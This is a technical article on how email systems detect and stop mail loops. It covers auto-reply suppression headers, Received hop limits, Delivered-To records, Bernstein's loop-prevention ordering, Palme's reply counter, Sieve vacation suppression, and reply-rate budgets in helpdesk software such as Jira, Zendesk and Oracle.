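| NDR | Reports of failed delivery |
| RN | Notices that the recipient has read the message |
| NRN | Notices that the recipient has not read the message |
| OOF | Out-of-office notices |
| AutoReply | Automatic replies other than out-of-office notices |
| All | Every kind of automatic response |
| None | No kind |

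A sender can combine values in any order, for example using "OOF, AutoReply" to ask holiday responders and other programs that reply automatically not to respond. Microsoft's *2.2.1.77 PidTagAutoResponseSuppress Property*, which describes how the software stores the setting, says the setting tells programs whether they "can forego" automated replies. That wording makes the field a request rather than a command.

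According to Microsoft's *2.2.3.2.14 Suppression of Automatic Replies*, software should ignore the whole field if any value in it is not on the list. A sender who writes "OOF, Vacation" may therefore receive the out-of-office notices that "OOF" alone would have stopped. The same document lets a sender use a Precedence field with any value instead of "All".

It is safer for a responder to send both fields, because Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, hasn't always respected the older marks. *X-Auto-Response-Suppress header* (George, 2012) quotes an administrator's 2012 complaint that Exchange ignored Precedence and the List- fields and sent out-of-office notices to list owners. The remedy was a filter that added "X-Auto-Response-Suppress: OOF" to all list mail. The monitoring program Checkmk adopted both fields for its alerts, according to its *email notifications set auto submitted headers*.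 Some other software also reads Microsoft's field. For example, code for the Dovecot mail server, hosted on openCode, withholds a vacation notice if the field contains "All" or "OOF".

However, the X-Auto-Response-Suppress field is poor evidence that a message is automatic. Al Farakh, who works on the helpdesk program Jitbit, reported in *Detecting Outlook autoreply/out-of-office emails and X-Auto-Response-Suppress header* that its developers added the field to a filter that discards bounces and automatic replies, and lost tens of useful messages the same day. A helpdesk can instead treat a message with this field like other doubtful mail, opening the case without sending an acknowledgement.

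### Where the marks fail

A mark works only if the receiving program acts on it, and even Microsoft's own products don't always follow Microsoft's field. PoliteMail, which sells mailing software for Outlook, warns customers that Exchange Online sends reports of failed delivery even when the field is set to suppress them.

Anyone can also forge or omit a label. Adding one to an ordinary message does little harm beyond suppressing some automatic replies, but omitting one is more useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker writes to one company's helpdesk and gives another company's helpdesk as the return path. The first helpdesk sends its acknowledgement to the second, which may acknowledge it in turn. Although the attacker's message has no label, the loop ends at once if the first helpdesk labels its acknowledgement and the second checks for the label. The second helpdesk still receives one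 unwanted reply.

A null return path can stop a notice from arriving. In *SES SMTP rejects bounce messages from Exim*, an administrator reported in 2023 that Amazon's mail-sending service had refused bounces because their return path was empty, even though the standards explicitly allow this. Spammers have made the problem worse. They leave the return path empty to confuse filters that rely on it, according to a contributor to *Suspicious incoming mails*, a 2025 discussion among users of the mail server SmarterMail. An administrator whose notices don't arrive for either reason can switch to the special return address that Moore allows.

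A helpdesk usually wants the customer to answer its acknowledgement. The customer still can if the return path is null, because people's mail programs send replies to Reply-To or From. But the helpdesk won't receive a bounce if the customer mistyped their address, and a customer's program that replies only to the return path can't answer. If From and Reply-To also lead to an unattended address, such as "noreply", the customer can't answer either.

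The helpdesk can instead use a return path that collects failure reports and never replies, put its case address in Reply-To, and label the acknowledgement "auto-replied". Recipients can then reply to the case, but a loop is still possible. If an Outlook rule ignores the label and replies to the Reply-To address, its message will reach the program that opens cases and sends acknowledgements. Moore allows a responder to direct replies to another responder, or to itself, only if it prevents any resulting loops.

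## Counting hops and recording where a message has been

As a message travels, its header builds up a record of where it has been. A mail server can use this record to count how many servers have already handled the message and refuse it above a limit. A mailing list or forwarding address can check whether the message has been there before. Both methods work well against forwarding loops but miss most reply loops, because a responder usually gives each reply a new header with no history in it.

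### How a hop limit works

Every mail server adds a Received field to the top of each message it accepts. The field normally records which server handed the message over, which server accepted it and when. Ana's work and home accounts, for example, forward to each other, so a colleague's message gains at least two Received fields on every round trip. If the servers allow 30 Received fields, one of them refuses the message after about 15 round trips and the colleague receives a failure report.

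Looking for its own name in these fields is a less reliable test for a server than counting them. Servers write the fields in irregular ways, and Bernstein advises treating everything before the timestamp as text for human readers. A message may also have a good reason to visit the same server twice. Crocker points out in *Delivered-To Email Header Field* that this can happen when a message goes through a mailing list, because one server handles mail for many addresses.

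Counting hops is an old technique. The Received field became standard in late 1982. In *SMTP RFC* (2014), an IETF mailing list discussion, a former developer of the mail system MMDF recalled that MMDF used the field to detect loops in the 1980s.

Klensin calls simple counting "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a large limit, normally at least 100 Received fields. Servers may use another method, but they must have some way to detect and stop trivial loops. The IETF intends to publish Klensin's revision as an Internet Standard, its highest grade. In May 2026 the IETF's status page showed that the revision was held up because it cites a document not yet ready for publication. The revision cites companion guidance by Klensin and Murchison, which was waiting for input from its authors in November 2026. Administrators don't need to wait for either document, because the 2008 standard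 already supports a limit of 100.

Common mail servers mostly use lower limits:

| Mail server | Usual limit | Fields counted | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendmail | 25 | Received | Bernstein's undated page on header fields |
| Exim | 30 | Received | Exim's manual, copy from August 2026 |
| Postfix | 50 | Received | Postfix's manual for version 3.9.1 |
| qmail | 100 | Received and Delivered-To | Bernstein's undated page on header fields |

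The figures for Sendmail and qmail are old, so anyone running either program should check the limit in the installed version. According to Exim's *Main configuration*, the server gives up on a message when the count is greater than the limit, so a message with exactly 30 fields still gets through. Postfix likewise bounces a message only when the count exceeds its limit.

### The message with 29 hops

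A hop limit that is too low blocks genuine mail. In *suspected mail loop*, vetterlein (2023), an Exim user, traced a message that seemed to be looping and found 29 Received entries, all apparently legitimate. The message was an announcement from IBM that an office had closed because of a water leak. vetterlein guessed that it started on somebody's laptop and went through a gateway, a central mail server, a group server, some mail automation, a list sender and several virus checks. It then passed through vetterlein's own relay and internet provider.

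Exim's limit on that machine was 30, so the message could have made only one more hop. vetterlein expected later announcements to take the same route and decided to raise the limit to 50, which another user was already using. Dukhovni (2023) noted in the same discussion that 50 was also Postfix's default.

The number of fields can exceed the number of organisations involved by a wide margin. Jackson (2020), in *Default received_headers_max should be increased dramatically*, had heard of a genuine message blocked by a limit of 25, then found 17 Received fields on a message sent to a distribution list at work. Some of the causes lay inside single organisations:

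- Microsoft Exchange added three fields each time a message passed through it.
- Exchange Online added three more, plus one for its spam filter, so an organisation moving from one system to the other could add seven.
- Administrators now tend to run each task on a separate machine, and each machine adds its own field.

A list or an alias can send the message through many of the same hops again. Jackson therefore asked Exim's developers to raise the default hop limit from 30 to 100.

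Pennock (2020), replying to Jackson, had seen messages reach 30 hops only in loops. Pennock thought routes between organisations had become simpler, since organisations now usually deliver straight to each other and few lists feed other lists. But Pennock accepted Jackson's point about complexity within organisations and found a limit of 100 reasonable. Notes kept with Exim's source code had argued for the lower figure on the ground that even a couple of forwardings don't bring a message anywhere near 30, but IBM's announcement came within one field of 30.

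Dukhovni objected to 100 because, even if Exim accepted messages with that many fields, any Postfix server further along the route would still bounce them at 50. Dukhovni suggested 50 as a compromise and had seen no complaints about it, but Exim's default has stayed at 30.

These scattered reports can't show how often a limit of 30 blocks genuine mail, but they do show that the limit has to allow for the longest legitimate route, which may be much longer than the usual one. In an ordinary forwarding loop, a higher limit does little harm. Raising it from 30 to 100 lets a message make about 70 more hops before it stops, and Jackson noted that faster computers have made it less urgent to stop loops early. A higher limit can do much more harm if the loop makes extra copies of the message.

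When a server refuses a message for having too many hops, the administrator can read the message's Received fields from the bottom up. If the same few servers recur in the same order, the message is probably looping. If the route makes sense from start to finish, as vetterlein's did, the limit is too low.

### Where the count misleads

A message can have a high hop count because of a loop it has already left. *More intelligent mail loop detection* (Youngman, 2007) describes messages to which one outside server had repeatedly added its own Received field. The messages had left that loop by the time they reached Youngman's server, which bounced them anyway. Youngman asked for a check on whether the server had received a message before, so that it would accept a message arriving for the first time, whatever its hop count.

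Messages can also exceed the hop limit when one mailing list feeds another. The list program ezmlm normally keeps a message's Received fields so that people can trace its route. According to ezmlm-idx's *Limiting Received headers in outgoing messages*, a message that has come through a sublist can therefore exceed the limit on poorly configured Sendmail servers and bounce. Removing old Received fields at the list avoids these bounces, but it also resets the count. If a subscriber's account forwards list mail back to the list, the count is reset on each pass and never reaches the limit.

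Two users of the list program Mailman discussed this risk in 2010. In *maximum hop count exceeded*, Taylor (2010) accepted that a loop could escape the hop limit in this way, but thought Mailman would still catch it using X-BeenThere, another header field for detecting loops.

### Delivery records

X-BeenThere is a delivery record, a field that names an address the message has already reached. A mailing list adds its own address to each message it distributes and refuses any message that already carries it. The list can therefore stop a loop the first time a message returns instead of the thirtieth.

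Delivered-To serves the same purpose for any address, including one that only forwards mail. Crocker's RFC 9228 describes the practice, which dates from the 1990s. When the mail transport system hands a message to a mailbox, list or forwarding program, the receiving system should add a Delivered-To field containing the address used for that delivery. Each new field goes at the top of the header, and no server may reorder the Delivered-To and Received fields. Together they show the whole route, with the first delivery at the bottom.

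Crocker defines a loop narrowly, as the same copy of a message reaching the same address more than once. If Ana receives one copy directly and another through the gardening list, that is not a loop, because neither copy has reached her before. Each copy has its own header and its own record of where it has been.

Delivered-To can also reveal loops that hop counts miss. On many systems, users can forward mail from one local account to another without using SMTP. Levine, quoted in *loop homework, not an experiment, draft-crocker-email-deliveredto* (2021), explained that this forwarding usually adds no Received field but does add Delivered-To, which breaks a loop from A to B to C and back to A. By default, however, Postfix sets the address for this field once, at the start of a delivery attempt, instead of updating it at every alias. Its manual warns that the older method can use a lot of resources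 when aliases are deeply nested, because forwarded mail ties up a queue file and a process each time the address changes.

X-Loop is an informal field that a responder adds to its own messages, usually with its address as the value. The responder then ignores any incoming message that contains the same value. In the RIPE NCC loop, the responder was answering its own messages, so X-Loop would have stopped the loop after one notice, provided the list left the field in place.

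A delivery record works only if each program writes the same value every time and other programs don't change it. A program that checks the record can also reject mail that isn't looping. If Ana takes an old message from the gardening list and resends it to the list with its full header, the list software finds the list's address in the record and rejects the message. She can avoid this by starting a new message and pasting in the text.

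Recording where a message has been can also reveal private addresses. Suppose mail to Ana's public address goes first to a private one and then to her mailbox. If she forwards a message with its full header, the recipient can see every address along the way. Crocker thinks this discloses more than Received fields usually do.

Crocker published the document as an experiment, through a channel for independent authors and without the IETF's approval, to find out whether developers of mail software are interested and whether wider use causes operational problems. An administrator can't assume that every forwarding address on a route keeps such a record.

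### Two lists that subscribe to each other

Suppose the gardening list subscribes to a seed-swapping list, and the seed list subscribes to the gardening list. Carla posts a question to the gardening list, and both lists use Delivered-To:

1. The gardening list finds no record of its own address in Carla's message. It adds one and sends a copy to each subscriber, including the seed list.
2. The seed list finds the gardening list's address but not its own. It adds its own and sends a copy to each of its subscribers, including the gardening list.
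3. The gardening list finds its own address and refuses the message.

When the message returns to the gardening list, the relevant part of its header looks like this:

```
Received: from seeds.example by garden.example
Delivered-To: list@seeds.example
Received: from garden.example by seeds.example
Delivered-To: list@garden.example
Received: from mail.example.net by garden.example
From: Carla <carla@example.net>
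To: list@garden.example
```

The second Delivered-To field from the top ends the loop. Each subscriber has received one copy from each list they belong to. The refusal may produce a failure report, which goes to the seed list's administrator because a list puts its administrator's address in the return path. The administrator is the right person to tell because the seed list sent the copy that came back.

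Suppose the lists keep no delivery records and rely on a hop limit of 30. If each arrival at a list adds one Received field, the lists distribute the message 30 times between them before one refuses it. Every gardening subscriber receives 15 copies, and anyone on both lists receives 30. At the recommended limit of 100, the figures are 50 and 100. The hop limit ends the loop, but hundreds of subscribers may have complained by then.

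### Bernstein's ordering

*Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) sets out a scheme intended to prevent every kind of mail loop, and describes the programs in Bernstein's own mail server, qmail. It covers any program that sends one or more messages as a result of receiving one, including relays and mailing lists as well as responders.

Bernstein arranges all possible messages in one long list:

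| Position | Kind of message | Order within the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Ordinary messages | 0 hops, 1 hop, 2 hops and so on |
| Middle | Bounces and other messages with a null return path | 0 hops, 1 hop, 2 hops and so on |
| Bottom | Double bounces, which tell the local administrator that a bounce has failed | 0 hops, 1 hop, 2 hops and so on |

A message's hop count here is its total number of Received and Delivered-To fields. Every message a program sends must be further down this list than the message that caused it. A relay satisfies the rule by adding a Received field, and a forwarding address or mailing list does so by adding a Delivered-To field. A failure report has a new header and starts again at 0 hops, but it is still further down because bounces come after ordinary messages in the list. If the report also fails, the resulting double bounce is further down again, and if that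 fails, no further message is sent.

No message can therefore lead back to an earlier position, but a chain could still go on forever if the hop numbers kept rising within one kind of message. A hop limit prevents this. If programs refuse messages with more than *L* hops, each kind has *L* + 1 positions, from 0 to *L*, and the whole list has 3(*L* + 1). Each message in a chain needs a lower position than the last, so no chain can contain more than 3(*L* + 1) messages, or 303 with a limit of 100.

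Bernstein regards the hop limit as a last resort and adds two rules that normally end a chain much sooner. The first, for relays, is that each step must move the message closer to its destination. A domain publishes a list of the servers that accept its mail and gives each a preference number, where lower means closer. If garden.example lists server A at 10 and server B at 20, B may pass a message to A, but A may not pass it back. A server missing from the list is treated as having a distance of 100,000. Because the distance falls at every step, relays can't send a message in a circle.

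Once a message arrives, a forwarding address or mailing list refuses it if a Delivered-To header already lists that same address. A chain can therefore use each address only once, and because the number of addresses is finite, the chain must end even without a hop limit.

The scheme depends on other people's servers following the same rules. Bernstein warns that those servers can defeat any method of preventing loops, but he reports that qmail's programs repeatedly stopped loops when other servers failed in typical ways.

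### Three accounts and 2⁵⁰ bounces

Bernstein's guarantee limits the length of a chain but not the number of chains. He illustrates the danger with a user who wants all mail to reach all three of their accounts, and so sets each account to forward to the other two. Somebody then writes to the first account.

Without delivery records, every copy that arrives produces two more. There are 2 copies after the first round of forwarding, 4 after the second and 1,024 after the tenth. The gain is 2, as it was for the two responders on a mailing list, but here the programs multiply a single message. When a copy exceeds the hop limit, the server stops it and sends a bounce to the original sender. A limit of 50 would produce 2⁵⁰ bounces.

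The same calculation for other common limits shows how much the choice matters:

| Hop limit | Bounces to the sender |
|---|---|
| 25 | 33,554,432 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 50 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a million bounces a second, the third row would take more than 35 years. A real mail system would run out of disk space, or someone would shut it down, before then. A higher hop limit lets genuine mail take long routes but makes a multiplying loop far worse, and even the lowest limit in the table allows 33 million bounces. Delivery records remove this conflict by stopping the loop before it reaches the hop limit.

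If all three accounts use Delivered-To, the message takes this course:

1. The first account adds its record and forwards the message to the second and third.
2. The second and third each add a record and forward two copies, one to each of the other accounts. The first account refuses both copies it receives. The second and third accept the copies they receive from each other, which don't yet contain their addresses.
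3. Those two accepted copies produce four more. By now each copy lists all three accounts, so all four meet a refusal.

That makes 10 forwarded copies and 6 bounces. Two accounts with delivery records are enough to keep the number small, because every loop among the three passes through at least one of them. If only one account keeps delivery records, the other two keep passing the message back and forth and send that account a copy each time. Bernstein puts the total at a few hundred bounces with typical hop limits.

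Messages can also multiply, on a smaller scale, without a loop. Suppose a mailing list has 20 dead addresses and sends its bounces to a second list, which has 3 dead addresses. Each post produces 20 bounces, and each bounce fails at 3 addresses, so the administrator receives 60 double bounces. Checking Delivered-To doesn't help because there is no loop, and the only remedy is to remove the dead addresses.

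### Why reply loops escape

A hop limit can't stop Ana and Ben's exchange of holiday notices, because each notice is a new message and its count starts again. Delivered-To doesn't help either, because Ben's responder leaves the notice's record of delivery to Ben out of its reply. When the reply reaches Ana, it contains only a record of delivery to her.

X-Loop fails for the same reason. It only protects a responder from its own messages coming back. Ana's responder marks its notice, but Ben's responder replies with a new message that lacks the mark, so Ana's doesn't recognise it.

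Bernstein's scheme avoids the problem by never allowing a program to answer an ordinary message with an entirely new ordinary message. A holiday responder must send its notice with a null return path, which moves the exchange down to the bounces, and must not answer a message that has one. Ben's notice therefore gets no reply. Programs that answer with an ordinary message, such as a service that processes a text and returns it, must keep the Received and Delivered-To fields from the message they are answering. If two such programs start answering each other, the loop is short:

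1. Ben's program receives a message from Ana's, adds a record of delivery to Ben, and sends its answer with the old fields still in the header.
2. Ana's program adds a record of delivery to Ana and answers in the same way.
3. Ben's program finds its own record and refuses to answer.

The second program can stop this loop only if the first has preserved the record. Most responders write a new header instead, as the responder in Moore's model does. Counting replies therefore requires a number that each responder copies from one message to the next.

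### Palme's reply counter

Palme proposed such a number in May 1997, in the draft that added an "inter-application" keyword to the Auto-Submitted field. The keyword was for messages between two programs, such as a weather station sending temperatures to a database. A program that answered any message labelled as automatic had to use this keyword, followed by a number.

The number starts at 0 for a message that isn't an automatic answer to another automatic message. Each automatic answer to a labelled message must carry that message's number plus one. If a labelled message has no number, the program treats it as 0 and numbers its answer 1.

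An earlier version of the draft counted down, with the sender expected to control the loop. Counting up let the recipient decide at what number to stop answering. Palme set no maximum and intended the counter to supplement other defences.

Suppose a garden centre and its seed supplier both run helpdesks that acknowledge every message, and both refuse to answer a message numbered 3 or higher. A member of the garden centre's staff writes to the supplier from the helpdesk's address. Each message passes through three servers:

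| Step | Sender | Auto-Submitted field | Received fields on arrival | Recipient's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member of staff | Absent | 3 | Answers |
| 2 | Supplier's helpdesk | auto-replied (counts as 0) | 3 | Answers |
| 3 | Garden centre's helpdesk | inter-application 1 | 3 | Answers |
| 4 | Supplier's helpdesk | inter-application 2 | 3 | Answers |
| 5 | Garden centre's helpdesk | inter-application 3 | 3 | Stays silent |
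| 6 | Supplier's helpdesk | None, because it sends nothing | – | – |

The loop ends after four automatic messages, although the hop count never changes. It would also end if only one helpdesk enforced the limit. For example, if only the garden centre's did, the supplier would send a message numbered 4 at step 6, and the garden centre would not answer it.

The counter works only if both helpdesks maintain the number. Suppose the supplier runs older software that labels every acknowledgement "auto-replied" and ignores the number on incoming mail. The garden centre reads each acknowledgement as 0 and answers with 1, so the number never reaches 3 and the loop continues indefinitely. The customer's Outlook rule in the ServiceNow loop would also defeat the counter, because it wrote a new message each time.

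Moore's simpler rule does better in the exchange with the older software. If the garden centre doesn't answer anything labelled "auto-replied", the loop ends at step 2. The counter is useful only when programs have a reason to answer each other several times, for example to place an order, confirm it and arrange delivery. AI agents that negotiate by email would also have a reason to do this. A limit of 3 might cut off a genuine exchange, while a limit of 50 would let a pointless one run for 51 automatic messages.

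The counter has the same weakness as a hop limit when a loop multiplies messages. With the two responders that answer every message on a mailing list, including their own, a limit of 3 allows 2 messages numbered 0, 4 numbered 1, 8 numbered 2 and 16 numbered 3, for a total of 30. That is bearable, but a limit of 10 would allow 4,094.

Moore's standard has no such counter, apparently mainly because the label's draft no longer included loop control by July 1997. It is less clear why Palme's changes had proved controversial. One likely difficulty is that the counter worked only if every responder in a loop copied and increased a number, at a time when many didn't even label their replies.

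## Limiting replies to one correspondent and stopping a running loop

Unlike Palme's counter, a responder's record of its own replies doesn't depend on anyone else's software. Ana's responder can check whether it has already written to Ben this week and, if so, send nothing, whether or not Ben's notices carry a label. Holiday notices can have a very strict limit, because one a week is enough to tell someone that Ana is away. A helpdesk has to answer the same customer many times, so its limit must be looser, and some loops will run for a while before they reach it.

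### Remembering who has had a reply

Sender suppression means remembering who has received an automatic reply and not answering them again for a set time. Moore recommends a default of seven days for notices saying that a person can't read or answer mail, however many messages the sender writes in that time.

Many mail servers let users set this up in Sieve, the language for mail-sorting rules. Showalter and Freed (2008), in *Sieve Email Filtering*, define a "vacation" command for the purpose. Ana's script might look like this:

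```
require "vacation";
vacation :days 7
         :handle "summer"
         :addresses ["ana@example.org", "a.ruiz@example.org"]
         "I am away until 20 July.";
```

":days" sets the suppression period. If Ana leaves it out, the server uses 7 days, or its own minimum (normally 1 day) if that is longer. A server may also set a maximum, which must be more than 7 days and should be more than 30.

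The server records which notice it sent and to which return path. If Ana's script has one text for messages about seed orders and another for everything else, Carla can receive both in the same week. Showalter and Freed require this because a correspondent who has received the general notice may still need the specific one. A script can override this behavior by giving several texts the same ":handle", which makes the server treat them as a single notice.

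A server that identifies a notice by its finished text could fail to recognize a repeat. Suppose Ana's script copies the incoming subject line into her own. In a loop, each reply quotes the subject of the one before, so the text is different every time and a comparison would find no match. Showalter and Freed therefore require servers to compare the template without the subject filled in. An AI agent that writes new text for every message has no template to compare, so it should use only the address to check whether it has already replied.

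Servers may limit how many replies they record, but the limit must be at least 1,000, and they should discard the oldest records first. They may also erase the records when the user edits the script. If Ana corrects a typo in her notice halfway through her holiday, people who have already received it may get it again.

A week between replies is too long for some notices. George and Leiba (2011), in *Sieve Vacation Extension*, added a ":seconds" setting so that, for example, the responder of someone in a meeting can answer each sender at most once every half hour. They also allow a value of 0, which turns suppression off so that a company can acknowledge every message. They advise developers to consider how many replies a small value could produce, and permit additional limits. In the Dovecot mail server, the ":seconds" setting is unavailable until an administrator enables it, and the shortest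 period is one day by default, according to Dovecot's *Pigeonhole Sieve*, which also recommends against zero.

### Two responders with seven-day memories

Suppose Ana's and Ben's responders have no other defence. They don't label their notices, check for labels or use a null return path, but each remembers for seven days whom it has answered. As before, each waits five seconds before replying, and delivery is instant. Ana writes to Ben on a Monday morning:

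| Time | Message that arrives | Recipient's record of earlier notices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Ana's own message reaches Ben | None to Ana | Ben's responder prepares a notice |
| 09:00:05 | Ben's notice reaches Ana | None to Ben | Ana's responder prepares a notice |
| 09:00:10 | Ana's notice reaches Ben | One to Ana, 5 seconds ago | Silence |

The exchange consists of one message from a person and two from programs. If Ana writes again on Thursday, Ben's responder sends nothing. If she writes on Tuesday of the following week, both records will have expired, and the two responders will each send another notice.

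The loop stops even if only one responder keeps a record of whom it has answered. If only Ben's does, the messages are the same as when both do. If only Ana's does, Ben's responder also answers her notice, and the exchange ends after three automatic messages instead of two.

The endless exchange that Lewis reported to other Exim users lacked this protection. Lewis had tried to limit the rate of replies but couldn't get it to work, and asked them for a working example.

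Suppression ends a loop only if the other side's answer arrives before the record expires. It nearly always will with a seven-day period, but it may not with the half-hour period for meetings. Suppose Ana's responder uses the half-hour setting and writes to a helpdesk that collects its mail once an hour and acknowledges everything. Each acknowledgement reaches Ana about an hour after her last notice. The record expired half an hour earlier, so her responder answers again, and the two programs send 24 messages each per day for as long as the setting stays on.

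### A new address every time

A memory of addresses is no use against a correspondent whose address keeps changing. Suppose Ana has written to a seed supplier whose helpdesk opens a new case for every message and acknowledges it from an address that contains the case number. Her responder has a seven-day memory and no other working defence:

| Ana's notice | Address it answers | Found in memory? | What the supplier's helpdesk does |
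|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | case-1041@seeds.example | No | Opens case 1042 |
| 2nd | case-1042@seeds.example | No | Opens case 1043 |
| 3rd | case-1043@seeds.example | No | Opens case 1044 |
| 1,000th | case-2040@seeds.example | No | Opens case 2041 |

If each side takes five seconds to reply, Ana's responder sends a notice every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. A memory limited to 1,000 records fills in about 2 hours and 47 minutes. After that, each new case number replaces the oldest record, so people who already received Ana's notice may get it again.

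Addresses like these are common. Zendesk, whose helpdesk software limits mail from each user, warns that the limit fails against systems that use a new address for each automated message. *Re*, a 2008 message to the IETF's SMTP list, says mailing lists have put information about individual messages into their return paths since at least 1998. It also calls Moore's advice to answer the return path "already dubious in 2004", because much list software treated anything sent to such an address as a bounce.

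Ordinary senders can have changing addresses too. Some mail servers add a tag to the return path of outgoing mail so they can recognise genuine bounces. PSCS, a mail software company, explains that user@example.com then becomes something like prvs=tag=user@example.com, with the tag calculated partly from the time. A responder should strip the tag before it looks up the address in its memory, but it must still send the reply to the full address.

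Stripping doesn't help with the seed supplier, whose address is really different each time. Counting by domain would help, since every address ends in seeds.example, but a limit on a large public mail provider's domain would treat millions of unrelated people as one correspondent. Adding a limit on the total number of automatic replies is safer. If Ana's responder may send 100 notices a day, the loop ends after about 17 minutes. Other people who write later that day won't hear that she is away, which is a small loss.

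The mail provider may also limit the total number of messages an account receives, but this limit is usually too high to stop a loop. Google lets a Gmail account receive 60 messages a minute and 3,600 an hour, and normally stops new mail for about 24 hours if the account reaches either limit. The loop with the seed supplier would bring Ana only six messages a minute. A loop fast enough to reach Google's limit would stop her from receiving mail from anyone.

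### Budgets for services that answer repeatedly

A helpdesk can't wait seven days before acknowledging a customer's next question. Instead it can use a reply budget, which limits how many messages a responder may send, or a pair of responders may exchange, within a set time or conversation. After the exchange exceeds its budget, the responder stays silent for a period called a cooldown. Most helpdesk products count incoming messages, on the assumption that each one would trigger a reply.

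Jira Service Management, Atlassian's helpdesk software, counts the messages from each address over 15 minutes. If the count exceeds a threshold, Jira blocks further mail from that address and logs a potential mail loop, according to Atlassian's *How to solve Jira Service Management mail loops*. The default threshold is 5, according to Maduro in *JIRA application restarts reset the Message Threshold in JIRA*. Cortvriendt (2020), who wanted to stop Jira notifying one particular address, decided to start with a threshold of 3.

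The block lasts 15 minutes, and administrators can't change its length. Angélica, answering a question on Atlassian's user forum, tested it and found that Jira accepted mail from the address again after that time. Even a short block can end a loop, because each message is a reply to the one before it, and once Jira ignores a message, the other program has nothing left to answer. But the next genuine notification to the same correspondent can start another loop, and Jira will again accept five messages before it blocks the address.

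Oracle's customer-service product, B2C Service, combines a budget with two other tests. Oracle's *Email Loop Detection* describes how its mail program deletes a message in any of these cases:

- Duplicates: it has already processed a message with the same address, subject, sending date and body in the same mailbox during the same run.
- Its own mail: the message's Reply-To address belongs to one of the system's own mailboxes.
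- Too many messages: the address has already sent 23 messages within 12 hours.

The test for duplicates probably catches few reply loops, because each new holiday notice has a new sending date. It works better on a message that arrives twice. The Reply-To test prevents loops between two of the company's own mailboxes. Only the budget can stop an exchange with an outside responder that sends new, unlabelled messages, by discarding the 24th message without answering it.

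Oracle applies the limit to each mailbox separately. In the example in Oracle's *Preventing incidents from a contact's auto-responder*, a customer who sends 33 messages to three mailboxes, at most 12 to any one of them, loses none. A loop spread over several mailboxes would get through too. The same page describes a more serious problem with web forms. All submissions through a form count as coming from one contact, so the 24th enquiry in 12 hours disappears even if 24 different people wrote. Oracle advises setting the limit to zero, which turns it off for ordinary email too.

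Zendesk accepts 20 emails an hour from one user, holds the next 20 as suspended tickets for staff to review, and rejects the rest. Staff can recover a customer's 21st message, unlike in Oracle's system, which deletes a customer's 24th. When Zendesk detects a loop, it also blocks the sender for an hour, according to its help page on the causes of suspension.

Limiting outgoing replies avoids losing customers' mail. The helpdesk program Znuny limits how many emails it sends to any one address, with a default of 40. A customer who wrote often would miss only some acknowledgements, and their messages would still reach staff. A loop would still end, because the other system would stop receiving messages to answer.

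### Reply-all storms

A limit for each correspondent also fails when many people write once each. In a reply-all storm, someone sends a message to a very large distribution list and recipients reply to the whole list, often to ask others to stop. Automatic responders that reply to all can add to the storm. Microsoft's protection against these storms counts replies in a conversation instead of messages from an address.

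When it introduced the feature, as described in Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online* (2020), the system looked for 10 reply-alls to more than 5,000 recipients within 60 minutes. It then blocked further replies to the conversation for four hours and sent a failure report to anyone who tried. A year later Microsoft changed the defaults and let administrators adjust most of them. Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings* (2021), which the company last updated in March 2023, gives these values:

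| Setting | Default | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Reply-alls | 10 | 2 to 20 |
| Sliding window | 60 minutes | Fixed |
| Block | 6 hours | 1 to 24 hours |

At the default limit, ten replies to 2,500 people produce 25,000 deliveries before the block begins. An administrator could cut this to 5,000 by lowering the limit to two replies, but Shaughnessy, a program manager at Microsoft, warned that limits below five would probably block genuine discussions. He expected organisations that chose five to end up raising the limit towards ten. The system doesn't examine what people write, so it can't distinguish ten requests to leave a list from ten useful answers to a question.

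Microsoft (2022) later added a report on past storms and an alert to administrators when one begins. The alert matters because a six-hour block on a conversation about, say, a building closure could stop people from sending corrections.

### The slowest loop a budget can catch

Suppose a responder accepts *N* messages from one address in any period of *W* seconds, and a steady loop delivers one every *d* seconds. The first message over the limit is number *N* + 1, which arrives *N* × *d* seconds after the first. If the first message is still inside the window at that moment, the responder detects the loop. This requires *N* × *d* < *W*, or:

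*d* < *W* / *N*

If messages are further apart than that, the oldest drops out of the count before the next one takes the total over the limit, so the loop can run indefinitely.

Jira's default limit of 5 messages in 900 seconds stops a loop only if the messages arrive less than 180 seconds apart. At 170-second intervals, the sixth message arrives 850 seconds after the first, and Jira blocks it. At 190-second intervals, the sixth arrives after 950 seconds, when the first no longer counts, so Jira accepts it and every later message, about 455 a day.

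The responder counts only messages from the other side, so the gap *d* between them covers the whole round trip. If Ana's and Ben's responders each wait 100 seconds, Ben's messages reach Ana 200 seconds apart, and a detector set to Jira's default would miss them.

| Limit | Messages allowed | Window | Catches gaps shorter than | Most an undetected steady loop can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira's default | 5 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 480 a day |
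| Zendesk's | 20 | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 480 a day |
| Oracle's default | 23 | 12 hours | About 31 minutes | 46 a day |
| Moore's default for absence notices | 1 | 7 days | 7 days | 1 a week |

Jira's and Zendesk's limits catch the same loops, since both allow an average of one message every three minutes. Jira stops a fast loop sooner, after 5 messages instead of Zendesk's 20, but it also blocks a customer who sends six quick questions. In the formula, sender suppression has a budget of one message. It is the only limit in the table that would catch the loop described at the start, in which Ana's and Ben's responders each wait an hour before replying, so each receives a message every two hours.

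The formula assumes that the responder blocks the first message over the limit. Some products act as soon as the count reaches the limit, which shifts the cutoff slightly. According to WHMCS's *Email Loop Errors*, its billing and support software for web hosts blocks an address by default once it has sent 10 emails in 15 minutes. Ten messages have nine gaps between them, so the cutoff is a gap of 100 seconds instead of 90.

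The formula also assumes a sliding window, which always covers the most recent *W* seconds. If a program instead resets its count every hour, a limit of 20 messages an hour allows a sender to deliver 20 just before the reset and 20 just after it.

### Busy customers and slow loops

A limit low enough to catch a slow loop may also block people. In replies to Cusick's *About mail loops and Zendesk email*, one company said its customers sent 20 or more messages at a time, nearly identical except for names and serial numbers. Another said it heard from customers and suppliers, including FedEx, more than 40 times an hour, and spent many working hours recovering suspended mail. Comparing message texts would not have helped the first company, because its customers' real requests looked as repetitive as a loop.

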